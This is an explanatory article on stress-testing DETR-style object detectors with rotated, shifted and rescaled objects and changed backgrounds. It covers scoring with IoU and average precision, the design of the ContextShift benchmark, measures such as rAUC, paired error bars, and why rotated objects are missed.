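# Image perturbations as a stress test for object detectors: rotation, occlusion and background changes in DETR and its successors

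## How does a DETR-style detector find objects, and how is it scored?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name ("dog", "bus") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras depend on detectors. Developers usually rank detectors by their accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary photographs. In a perturbation test, the tester instead counts the errors a detector makes on photographs altered in ways that leave the right answer clear, such as turning the dog upside down, hiding half of it or changing the background.

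Many of today's detectors are based on DETR ("detection transformer"), which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) developed at Facebook AI. It was the first widely used detector built around a transformer, the type of neural network also used in modern language models.

### When a box counts as correct

Human annotators draw a box around each object in the test images, and these boxes are the labels. The usual measure of agreement between a label and a detector's box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the label is a square 100 pixels on a side, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels would lower it to 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Only the first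 box meets the common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5.

A detector typically outputs far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with tiny scores, so the user discards every box that scores below a chosen confidence threshold. An accepted box is correct if it has the right class, reaches the required IoU with a label, and is the only box credited to that label. Any other accepted box is a false detection. A labelled object with no matching accepted box is a missed detection. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) show in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* that a badly chosen threshold produces many false or missed detections in YOLOv8, a fast convolutional detector.

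Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a single score threshold by using all of them. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that have a correct box. For example, a detector might output three boxes for two labelled dogs: a correct one with score 0.9, a false one with 0.6 and a correct one with 0.4. As the threshold drops to accept each box in turn, precision and recall are first 1 and 0.5, then 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.67 and 1. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. By the usual convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

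AP depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If a change to the image halved all three scores, AP would stay at 0.83, as long as the low-scoring boxes were still included in the calculation. But a user with a threshold of 0.25 would lose the second dog, whose score would drop to 0.2. A perturbation study may therefore report missed detections alongside AP. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) does so with a fixed threshold of 0.25, and computes AP at the single IoU requirement of 0.5.

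The standard dataset is COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 classes of object. The 2017 edition has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with an average of seven labelled objects per image. COCO's main score is a mean over the classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Papers call it AP or mAP and often report it on a scale from 0 to 100. A box with an IoU of 0.67 would pass only four of the ten thresholds, so a high score requires tight boxes as well as correct class names.

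### From pixels to boxes

Before DETR, the leading detectors were convolutional networks, which stack many layers of small filters that slide across the image with the same weights at every position. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector usually used for comparison, first generates candidate regions, then classifies and refines each one. YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors, skips the candidate regions and predicts classes and boxes densely over the whole image in a single pass.

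In dense prediction, several neighbouring positions each produce a box for the same dog. A step called non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates by deleting the lower-scoring box wherever two overlap by more than a set IoU. DETR was designed to work without this step. The newest YOLO now also omits it by default, as Jocher, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026).

DETR begins with a convolutional network, the backbone, which shrinks the picture by a factor of 32 in each direction. A photograph of 640 by 960 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 30 cells, each with 2,048 numbers that describe the patch and its surroundings. A further layer reduces these to 256 numbers per cell, and DETR flattens the grid into a sequence of 600 vectors. Flattening loses the layout, since a transformer treats its input as an unordered set. DETR therefore adds a positional encoding to each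 vector, a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that depends only on the cell's row and column. When Carion and colleagues left these encodings out altogether, AP fell from 40.6 to 32.8 (the baseline was trained for less time than the final model). The drop is large, though perhaps smaller than one might expect for a model with no explicit record of where its cells lie.

The encoder, a stack of six layers, then updates every vector using all the others. This operation is self-attention. For cells i and j it computes a weight

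αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where q and k are learned projections of the cells' vectors and positions, and d is the length of those projections. Cell i then receives an average of information from all 600 cells, with αᵢⱼ as the weights. Nothing in the formula favours nearby cells, so a patch of water in one corner can enter the description of a boat in the middle. Without the encoder AP fell by 3.9 points, and by 6.0 on large objects. Carion and colleagues suggest that the encoder helps to separate objects from one another, and their maps of the weights do show individual animals already standing apart at this stage.

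The decoder produces the boxes. It starts with 100 object queries, which are learned vectors that are the same for every image. Each query ends up as one box or as "no object". In each of the decoder's six layers, the queries use attention to exchange information with one another and then to take information from the encoder's 600 vectors. A small network then converts each query into class probabilities and four numbers that give the box's centre, width and height as fractions of the image's dimensions.

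Training has to settle which of the 100 outputs should answer for which labelled object. DETR pads the list of labels with "no object" until it too has 100 entries, then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. For a real object the cost of a pairing is

(box error) − (predicted probability of the correct class),

and for a "no object" entry it is constant. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. The box error adds up two terms. One is the plain difference between the coordinates, which by itself would penalise a large box more than a small one for the same relative mistake; the other is a variant of 1 − IoU, which does not depend on scale. Training then pushes each paired query towards the class and box of its object, and all remaining queries towards "no object".

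This pairing makes the clean-up step unnecessary. If two queries predict boxes for the same dog, only one can be paired with the label, and the loss penalizes the other for not predicting "no object". Carion and colleagues checked this by adding non-maximum suppression after each decoder layer. It raised AP after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information, and lowered AP slightly after the last layers, where it deleted correct boxes.

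When computing AP, the DETR paper replaced each "no object" prediction with the query's second most probable class and kept the box at that class's low confidence. This raised AP by 2 points compared with dropping these boxes, although a user with an ordinary confidence threshold would see few of them.

### Two properties that matter for altered images

In DETR, every part of the image can influence every predicted box, so a change far from an object may alter its score, class or box. How often this happens has to be measured, because attention need not spread evenly across the image. In the decoder, it falls mostly on an object's extremities, such as heads and legs. Convolutional detectors also use an object's surroundings, since a deep stack of filters covers a wide area, but DETR connects distant parts of the image more directly.

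DETR also predicts boxes in absolute image coordinates. Faster R-CNN corrects a candidate region and YOLO starts from a position on a grid, so their initial guesses move with the object. If a dog moves 100 pixels to the left, DETR has to predict different coordinates, possibly from a different query, because queries specialise by position and size. Its consistency under such shifts comes largely from the training images, and less from the architecture than in a convolutional detector.

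### From the 2020 model to its successors

Carion and colleagues compared DETR with Faster R-CNN-FPN+, a strengthened Faster R-CNN that combines feature maps of several resolutions (the "FPN", or feature pyramid network) and was trained for longer than usual (the "+"). Both scored 42.0 AP on COCO's validation images, but DETR scored 7.7 points higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and 6.1 points lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). These differences are calculated from the paper's table; its text gives 7.8 and 5.5. DETR's weakness on small objects is not surprising, because COCO defines small as under 32 by 32 pixels, and an object that size fills at most a few cells of DETR's grid. A finer grid was hardly practical, because doubling the resolution multiplies the computation in the encoder's self-attention by 16.

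Later designs worked on these limits, and *Object Detection with Transformers* (Shehzadi, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 of them. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) replaced attention over all cells with attention to a few sampled points around a reference point, and predicted the box centre as an offset from that point. This made finer feature maps practical, cut training from 500 passes over the data to 50, and raised AP on small objects to 26.4. RT-DETR (Zhao and colleagues) reached real-time speed. It applies self-attention only to the coarsest feature map, uses convolutions to merge scales, and takes its initial queries from promising locations in the image. In *D-FINE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the decoder outputs a probability distribution over possible offsets for each box edge, and every layer refines it. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues,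 2025) started from DINOv2, a transformer backbone pretrained on internet-scale data, and used an automated search to choose settings such as resolution and number of decoder layers.

These changes modify both of the properties above. Deformable attention samples only a few points per query, but RT-DETR retains full self-attention on its coarsest feature map, and some attention blocks in RF-DETR's backbone span the whole image. The recent models start each box from a guess that depends on the image, which makes them more like Faster R-CNN. Explanations of errors based on the 2020 model's architecture may therefore not apply to the detectors people use now.

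| Detector | COCO AP | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN-FPN+ | 42.0 | ResNet-50 backbone | Carion and colleagues |
| DETR | 42.0 | ResNet-50 backbone | Carion and colleagues |
| Deformable DETR | 43.8 to 46.2 | without and with added refinements | Zhu and colleagues |
| RT-DETR | 53.1 and 54.3 | 55.3 and 56.2 after extra pretraining | Zhao and colleagues |
| D-FINE | 54.0 and 55.8 | 57.1 and 59.3 after extra pretraining | Peng and colleagues |
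| RF-DETR | 48.0 to 61.8 | smallest to largest, with extra pretraining | Robinson and colleagues |
| YOLO26 | 40.9 to 57.5 | smallest to largest | Jocher and colleagues |

The extra pretraining uses Objects365, a second large set of labelled photographs, and adds roughly 2 to 3.5 points, so a fair comparison has to keep it constant. It also has to account for speed. The version of RF-DETR that scores 61.8 takes 98 milliseconds per image, while the next size down scores 60.1 in about 17 milliseconds. The largest YOLO26 takes about 12 milliseconds.

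A gain of a few points in COCO AP is weak evidence about how a detector will handle images unlike COCO's. Robinson and colleagues also trained and tested the detectors on Roboflow100-VL, a collection of 100 datasets from very different domains. On COCO, the large D-FINE scores 57.2 and a comparable RT-DETR scores 55.0. Across the 100 datasets, the two are almost equal, at 61.6 and 61.7. They suspect that D-FINE's settings are overfitted to COCO.

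## How is a perturbation test built and measured?

A perturbation test starts with a labelled photograph, say of a dog on a lawn. The tester makes one change, such as rotating the dog by 90 degrees, and works out where the correct box now lies. The tester then runs the detector on both the original and the altered photograph and compares the errors. The original is needed because the detector may have missed the dog even when it was upright. Most testers also repeat the change at several strengths, such as four different angles, to see how quickly the errors grow.

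### The new correct answer

Some changes should leave the detector's output alone. If the lawn becomes a beach and the dog stays where it was, the box and the class should stay the same too. After other changes the boxes must change in a known way: if the whole picture moves 5 pixels to the right, so should every box. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) covers both cases with a single condition,

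f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where x is the image, f the detector, T the change to the image and T′ the matching change to the boxes. A detector that meets the condition is invariant if T′ changes nothing, as with a new background, and equivariant if T′ moves the boxes in the same way as the image.

Software testers call such a condition a metamorphic relation. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing the traffic-light detectors of self-driving cars, uses relations of both kinds. Changing the weather should not affect the output, while repainting a red light green should change only the predicted colour. *TigAug* compares the detector's output on the altered image with its output on the original. This requires no human labels, but a detector that misses the same light in both images passes the test. Zlotnikov and colleagues instead score the outputs on both images against COCO's labels.

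If detections are scored against labels, the labels have to change with the image. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), which also used COCO's 5,000 validation images, rotates or flips the labelled boxes along with the picture. Rotation needs particular care because the sides of a COCO box are always horizontal and vertical. For example, if an oval object 200 pixels wide and 50 high is given a quarter turn, its correct box becomes 50 wide and 200 high. If the tester kept the old label, a perfect detection would overlap it by only 50 × 50 pixels, an IoU of 0.14, and would count as an error.

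At a rotation of 45 degrees, the tightest box around the oval is 146 pixels on a side. Rotating the four corners of the original box and drawing a new box around them would give 177 pixels instead. A perfect detection would have an IoU of just 0.68 with that larger box, so it would pass at 0.5 but fail COCO's stricter thresholds. It is safer to rotate the object's outline and draw the box around that.

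Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point to a similar problem in their own benchmark of blur, noise, camera faults and other degradations. Its elastic warp bends the image but doesn't move the labels, so the measured loss includes both real errors and the effect of outdated labels.

### How strong is a change?

Many benchmarks number the strength of their perturbations from 1 to 5. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level alters the image, and found that perturbations at the same level can alter it by very different amounts. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower the more the pixels differ from the original. At level 3 it is 24.5 decibels for pixelation and 12.3 for fog, so the squared pixel error is roughly 16 times as large for fog. The levels are not always in order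 either, since by this measure the elastic warp is stronger at level 1 (14.4 decibels) than at level 3 (18.7).

A large pixel difference does not necessarily make an object hard to detect, and Becker and colleagues offer these figures only as a description of the images. Geometric changes have natural units, such as degrees or a percentage of the image's width, but no common scale relates a 90-degree rotation to a 20% shift. Any ranking of rotation against translation therefore depends on the angles and distances tested.

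### The design of ContextShift

ContextShift is the most detailed recent test of this kind for DETR-style detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues started with COCO's 5,000 validation images and dropped 48 with no labelled objects, leaving 4,952. The published collection holds 131,885 images. By the paper's counts, 24,121 of these are unaltered copies for comparison and the other 107,764 are altered.

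| Change | Source images | Altered versions of each | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,582 | 4 | box under 25% of the image; no overlap with other labels or the image border at any angle |
| Shift | 1,355 | 4 | room to move by 40% of the image size in one direction; no overlap |
| Enlargement | 1,376 | 5 | box under 50% of the image; no overlap or overflow |
| Shrinking | 4,952 | 5 | none |
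| Solid-colour background | 4,952 | 5 | none |
| Smooth-gradient background | 4,952 | 4 | none |
| Low-frequency noise background | 4,952 | 4 | none |

The four geometric tests change only one object per image. LaMa, a neural network trained to remove objects from photographs, fills the hole where the object was by continuing the surrounding texture. The three artificial-background tests leave all the labelled objects unchanged and replace everything else with a plain pattern.

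Another test places objects on natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The software creates these composites during the test, so they are not part of the 131,885. Each object appears on 30 backgrounds, ranging from scenes where its class is rare to scenes where it is common. The backgrounds contain no detectable objects, because correctly finding an unlabelled car in the background would otherwise count as a false detection.

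The conditions for inclusion keep the labels clean, but they also make the test objects less representative of COCO. A rotated object never fills more than a quarter of the image and never touches its neighbours, which is not true of many objects in COCO. The geometric tests also use different sets of photographs. Each test is compared with its own unaltered originals, but a difference in results between, say, rotation and shrinking may be partly due to the photographs.

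Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors with their publicly released weights: Faster R-CNN, the medium-sized YOLO26M, and the DETR-style Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR. For the main error counts, they used a confidence threshold of 0.25 for every detector and kept each one's default post-processing. Detectors assign scores differently, so 0.25 may be a strict cut-off for one and a lenient one for another. Comparing a single detector's counts before and after the image is changed is therefore safer than comparing counts between detectors.

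### Measures of the damage

The main summary is the relative area under the curve (rAUC), which is AP averaged over the strengths of a change and divided by AP on the unchanged images. If P₁ to Pₙ are the AP values at strengths s₁ to sₙ, then

rAUC = Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) · (Pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ [(sₙ − s₁) · P_clean],

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs of strengths. A value of 1 means no loss on average.

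Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector has an AP of 0.60 on the originals, and 0.36, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.30 on objects turned by 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The area under the curve is

45 × 0.33 + 90 × 0.36 + 90 × 0.36 = 79.65.

Dividing by the range of 225 degrees gives an average AP of 0.354, and dividing that by 0.60 gives an rAUC of 0.59. Using the plain mean of the four values instead would give an rAUC of 0.575. The results differ because the area formula weights each angle by the gaps on either side of it, so 180 degrees counts for 40% of the result and 45 degrees for only 10%. These weights are somewhat arbitrary for rotation, since a turn of 270 degrees is the same as a turn of 90 degrees in the other direction and is therefore no stronger.

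A ratio also doesn't show how accurate the detector was on the unaltered images. A detector that falls from 0.70 to 0.49 has an rAUC of 0.70, and one that falls from 0.50 to 0.40 has an rAUC of 0.80, yet the first is more accurate on the altered images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used an earlier version of this ratio, with a plain mean over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. It ranked detectors by the mean, with the ratio and the clean score to be reported as additional information, which seems the better practice.

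Alongside AP, Zlotnikov and colleagues count missed detections, false detections and accepted boxes per image. They report each as a percentage change from the unaltered images, averaged over the perturbation strengths. Together, these measures help show how a detector fails. If it calls a dog a cat, the dog counts as missed and the cat as a false detection, so both kinds of error rise. If it returns nothing for the dog, missed detections rise, the number of boxes falls and false detections stay about the same, a pattern Zlotnikov and colleagues call prediction suppression.

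These percentages depend on how many objects the detector missed before the image was changed. If a detector misses 10 objects in 100 before the change and 20 after it, its misses increase by 100%. If another detector goes from 40 to 60, its misses increase by only 50%, although it misses 20 additional objects, compared with 10 for the first.

### No box, or a box with a low score?

When a detector returns nothing for the dog, it may have failed to place a box there, or it may have placed a good box and scored it below the threshold. In the second case, a user can recover the box by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false detections. Zlotnikov and colleagues use two measures to distinguish the two cases.

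The candidate existence rate is the share of labelled objects for which the detector outputs at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, even at very low confidence (the minimum score in their protocol is 0.01). The conditional score is the mean confidence of the best such box, over only the objects that have one in both the original and the altered image. The following invented example has 100 objects and two detectors that behave identically on the original images.

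| | Originals | Altered: boxes vanish | Altered: scores drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a well-placed box | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Scores of those boxes | all 0.8 | all 0.8 | 60 at 0.8, 30 at 0.2 |
| Missed at threshold 0.25 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Change in candidate existence rate | | −33% | 0 |
| Change in conditional score | | 0 | −25% |

Both detectors now miss 40 objects and differ only in the last two rows. A threshold sweep can check this difference. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the detector in the last column recovers 30 objects and the other recovers none. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran such sweeps from 0.50 down to 0.01. They recovered some of the lost objects, but a substantial gap remained, and the paper attributes most missed detections to boxes the detector never produced.

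That reading is harder to apply to DETR-style detectors, in which every object query outputs a box whether or not it has detected an object. "No box" can only mean that no box with a score of at least 0.01 fits the object. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) explains why scores near zero are ambiguous in these models. A very low score may come from a spare query, which training pushes towards zero confidence even when its box lies on an object, or from the query responsible for the object when the evidence is weak. If an altered image made that second query's score fall from 0.6 to 0.005, the candidate existence rate would count its box as missing, although the change was in confidence.

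*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists several ways to miss an object: a well-placed box with the wrong class, a badly placed box with the right class, a box with both errors, or no relevant box at all. The definition of candidate existence mentions overlap and score, but not class. If a well-placed "cat" box counts as a candidate for a dog, a classification error can cause a missed detection without changing either candidate measure.

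### The altered object or the whole image

In the geometric tests, one object changes and the rest of the photograph stays almost the same, so the result depends heavily on which objects the tester scores. The five detectors have an rAUC between 0.51 and 0.62 on the rotated objects alone, and between 0.92 and 0.94 on all labelled objects in the same images.

The losses in the second range are smaller only because most of the objects never moved. The average loss is 43% on the turned objects and 7% over the whole image, about a sixth as much. That is roughly what one would expect if one object in six or seven had been turned, and COCO has about seven labelled objects per image. The match is only approximate because AP is not a simple average over objects. A reader who saw only the whole-image score could easily conclude that rotation has little effect.

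Whole-image scores are still useful because a change to one object can affect the detection of others. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) argues that a good measure should cover every predicted box, including boxes on the background, and proposes measuring how much AP varies between shifted copies of an image. Zlotnikov and colleagues recommend reporting scores for both the whole image and the altered object, with the altered object's score as the main one for finding causes.

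The paper's candidate analysis shows why a measurement should always state which objects it covers. Rotation lowers the candidate existence rate by only 1.6%, while missed detections on the rotated objects nearly double. The paper does not specify which objects the 1.6% covers. If it covers every object in the image, the unrotated ones may hide a much larger drop among the rotated ones. If it covers only the rotated objects, missing candidate boxes can explain few of the missed detections.

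### Error bars from paired images

Every altered object has an unaltered twin, so the tester can compare results object by object. Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 objects in the original images. After the change it loses 60 of these but finds 20 that it had missed before, for a total of 760 and a net loss of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that loss is

√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0089,

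or about 0.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for tests of language models, and the statistics are the same here. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated 800 and 760 as results from two separate samples, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and the interval would run from 0.4 to 7.6. Pairing helps because most objects are easy in both images or hard in both, and these add almost nothing to the uncertainty about the change.

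The two totals are not enough to calculate the paired error. A fall from 800 to 760 could come from 40 losses and no gains, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points, or from 190 losses and 150 gains, which gives 1.8 points. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, describe the same problem in medical studies, which often publish only the totals, and show how to reconstruct the missing counts from a p-value. A perturbation study can avoid the problem by publishing its losses and gains.

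Zlotnikov and colleagues do not use the pairing in their error bars. They assume that the standard deviation of each count equals its mean, which they call conservative, and get a 95% interval of at most ±4.6% for rotation. This assumption understates the uncertainty for rare errors. Each image has one scored object, so it contributes either 0 or 1 missed detections. If a detector misses 10% of the objects, the standard deviation is 0.3, three times the mean, and the interval for 1,582 images is about ±15%. The near-doubling of missed detections under rotation is far too large to be noise, but a gap of a few percentage points between two detectors could be.

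AP needs another method because it depends on the ranking of all boxes together and has no value for a single object. The usual choice is the bootstrap, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes for an early detection contest. The evaluator draws as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. For a perturbation test, each draw should include both the original and the altered version of an image. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous rip currents in video, applies the same principle to pairs of models, scoring both on the same 1,000 resampled sets of videos.

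Sampling whole videos or images also accounts for related observations. Two dogs in one photograph share its lighting and background, and 30 images of one dog on different backgrounds all show the same dog. ContextShift's main test of natural backgrounds has 32,370 image-background pairs, but they come from 1,079 source images, each with a single labelled object. In Miller's language-model examples, accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large.

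None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. *RipBench* retrained two models with three random seeds each and found that AP at an IoU of 0.5 varied by 0.02 to 0.03, while a score that depended on a confidence threshold varied by about 0.04. ContextShift compares the five detectors using one set of released weights for each, so a small difference between two of them may reflect a particular training run rather than the architecture, however many images the test contains.

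## What does rotation do to a detector?

Rotation lowers average precision more than any other geometric change in ContextShift. Wrong labels can cause part of such a loss, and rotation makes them easy to produce.

### The correct box after a turn

A COCO box records only how far an object extends across and down the image. Many shapes fit the same box, and after a turn they need different ones. Suppose the box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the object in it turns by 30 degrees. A book that fills the whole box then has a width of

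100 cos 30° + 40 sin 30° = 107 pixels

and, by the same reasoning, a height of 85. An oval that just touches the four sides of the original box has a width of

2 √(50² cos² 30° + 20² sin² 30°) = 89 pixels

and a height of 61. The two new boxes share a centre, so the oval's box lies inside the book's, and their IoU is the ratio of their areas, about 0.60. If the tester used the book's box as the label for the oval, a perfect detection would fail at an IoU threshold of 0.75. A thin stick along a diagonal is a more extreme case. Its new box is 107 by 15 pixels if the turn lays it flatter, and 67 by 85 if the turn makes it steeper.

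Much of the software for rotating training images treats every object as a rectangle that fills its bounding box. It rotates this rectangle and draws a new upright box around it. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, call this the largest-box method. The resulting box always contains the object but is usually too big. To find a better estimate using only the original box, they generated random shapes that touch all four sides of a box, rotated them, and calculated the correct new boxes. Then they adjusted an outline step by step until the box around its rotated version had the highest average IoU with those correct boxes. Starting from a rectangle, the outline converged to the largest ellipse that fits in the original box. Their ellipse method rotates this ellipse and draws an upright box around it.

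The choice of label matters a great deal in training. Kalra and colleagues trained RetinaNet, a one-stage convolutional detector, on COCO photographs rotated by random angles. On test photographs rotated by about 30 degrees, its AP was 18.5 after training with largest-box labels and 30.0 with ellipse labels.

Even the ellipse gives only an estimate of the correct box for scoring. Its average IoU with the correct boxes was about 0.73, so a perfect detection would often fail at an IoU threshold of 0.75. Rotating the object's own outline removes the need to estimate, and COCO provides this outline, called a segmentation mask, for each labelled object.

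Quarter turns and half turns avoid the problem, because they either swap the box's width and height or leave both unchanged, whatever the object's shape. So 45 degrees is the only one of ContextShift's four angles that can produce wrong labels. Zlotnikov and colleagues do not specify whether they derived the new boxes from masks or from the old boxes. If they used the old boxes, round objects would be affected most. A ball 100 pixels across fits a 100-by-100 box at any angle, but after a 45-degree turn the largest-box method would give it a 141-by-141 box. The IoU between the two boxes would be exactly 0.5, so a perfect detection would only just pass a 0.5 threshold and a slightly smaller one would fail.

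Errors in the labels of the 45-degree images could not explain much of the overall result. These images have only a tenth of the weight in the rAUC for rotation, so correcting their labels could raise it by at most 0.10.

### What ContextShift found

The five detectors all lost a large part of their accuracy on the turned objects.

| Measure, turned objects only | Mean of five detectors | Range |
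|---|---|---|
| rAUC | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Missed detections | +93.5% | +61.9% to +147.0% |
| False detections | +6.1% | +1.0% to +11.7% |
| Accepted boxes | −30.2% | −41.3% to −21.1% |

These percentages do not show how many objects the detectors lost, but the rows can be combined to give a minimum. Let m be the share of objects that a detector misses before the turn, and f the number of false detections per object. If every accepted box counts as either correct or false, the detector starts with 1 − m + f accepted boxes per object. For D-FINE, missed detections rise by 87.1%, false detections rise by 10.0% and accepted boxes fall by 21.1%, so

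−0.871m + 0.100f = −0.211(1 − m + f),

which gives m = 0.195 + 0.287f. Since f cannot be negative, D-FINE missed at least 19.5 in 100 of these objects while they were upright, and at least 36.5 after the turn. That is at least 17 more. The same calculation for the other four detectors gives minimums between 20 and 25. These are substantial losses, given that the objects kept their size and stayed in the same place.

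Accuracy fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered at 180, and fell again towards 270. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an upside-down object keeps its coarse structure, which would explain the recovery. They take the second fall as a sign that symmetry does not fully account for the results.

The second fall is expected, because a turn of 270 degrees is a quarter turn in the other direction. If you mirror a photograph and turn it a quarter to the right, you get the mirror image of the original turned a quarter to the left. A network that handles mirrored photographs as well as the originals should therefore be about equally accurate after either turn. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, found the same pattern in image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box. ResNet-50,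 a convolutional classifier, was right on 49.7% of photographs after a quarter turn one way and 50.1% after a turn the other way.

### Do the boxes fail to form?

Under rotation, the candidate existence rate falls by just 1.6%, and the average score of the remaining boxes falls by almost as much, 1.4%. These results offer weak support for the view of Zlotnikov and colleagues that most missed detections come from missing boxes.

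The paper's appendix limits the candidate analysis to the altered object in the natural-background test but states no such restriction for the geometric tests, so these figures may cover other objects too.

The candidate figures almost certainly cover all labelled objects, most of which were never turned. If they covered only turned objects, the other results would also be very hard to explain. Nearly every turned object would still have a well-placed box with nearly the same score as before, and most of those boxes would still pass the threshold of 0.25. Any with the wrong class would count as false detections, but they would still be accepted. Yet the number of accepted boxes fell by 30%, and false detections hardly rose.

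The losses in AP suggest that about one object in six or seven was turned, which allows a rough correction. If the other objects were unaffected, the candidate existence rate among the turned ones fell by about 10%, and their average score fell by 8 to 10%. Missing boxes would then account for roughly half of the 17 to 25 additional misses per 100 objects, and lower scores could account for the rest. For example, if one object in eight had a box whose score fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the average score would fall by about 9% and the detector would miss 12 more objects in 100.

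Rotation probably makes a detector lose some candidate detections and give others lower scores. This fits the interpretation guide in the paper's appendix, which calls similar falls in candidate existence and score a compound failure. A lower confidence threshold could therefore recover some of the rotated objects. Testing for both effects directly would require the existence and score measures for the rotated objects alone, at each angle. Other researchers could calculate these, because the published dataset includes a file that identifies the altered object in each image.

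### Turning one object or the whole picture

ContextShift rotates one object and leaves the rest of the scene upright. A tester can also rotate the whole image, as happens when someone tilts a phone or a drone banks. A dog on a lawn then tilts with the lawn, so it still stands on the grass. An overturned car on a level road is closer to the single-object test.

Each method of rotation also changes the image in other ways. Rotating a square photograph by 45 degrees within a frame of the same size leaves about 17% of the frame blank and crops the same amount of the picture. Rotating a single object avoids this but leaves a seam around the object and a patch of artificially filled background. The seam and patch probably explain little of the loss under rotation in ContextShift, because its object-shifting test also cuts out objects, fills the gaps and pastes the objects elsewhere, and the mean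 rAUC on that test is 0.94.

Results for rotating whole COCO images are hard to find for the newer DETR-style detectors. Some comparisons of detectors on distorted images leave rotation out, as *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) did for COCO because rotation is not a typical disturbance in such photographs.

The closest results come from Kalra and colleagues, who rotated COCO's validation images and computed new bounding boxes from the segmentation masks. Their best version of RetinaNet scored 39.3 AP on upright images, 38.3 at 10 degrees, 36.0 at 20 and 32.7 at 30. It lost about a sixth of its AP at 30 degrees even though its training images had also been randomly rotated, mostly by less than 15 degrees. These scores are averages over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, whereas ContextShift uses only 0.5, so the drops in AP are not directly comparable.

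Classifier tests cover larger angles. Maheshwari tested classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and the other two are convolutional.

| Change to the whole photograph | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
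| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| Turned 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Turned 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Turned 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| Turned 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| Flipped left to right | 75.9 | 78.3 | 76.5 |

Flipping an image top to bottom leaves no blank corners, yet it lowers the classifiers' scores by 24 to 30 percentage points, so blank corners cannot be the main problem with rotation. A 180-degree rotation is the same as a top-to-bottom flip followed by a left-to-right flip. Since the left-to-right flip barely changes the scores, the top-to-bottom flip alone is a good approximation of a 180-degree rotation. By this measure, the classifiers do at most 2 points better at 180 degrees than at 90.

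The detectors in ContextShift may recover more because they also have to predict a box. A half turn keeps the box's proportions, but a quarter turn makes a standing person's tall, narrow box wide and low, a shape that few people have in the training photographs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. One test would be to score objects with nearly square boxes separately, since a quarter turn barely changes their proportions.

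### Unusual poses and upright backgrounds

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 image classifiers to see whether an upright background helps or hurts when the object is turned. They placed three-dimensional computer models of 17 objects, including a tank, a jeep and a park bench, on photographs of suitable scenes or on plain grey, and turned the objects around each of three axes to produce 27,540 images. Accuracy fell by 14.5% for the best network and by 45.5% for the worst, compared with nearly upright objects.

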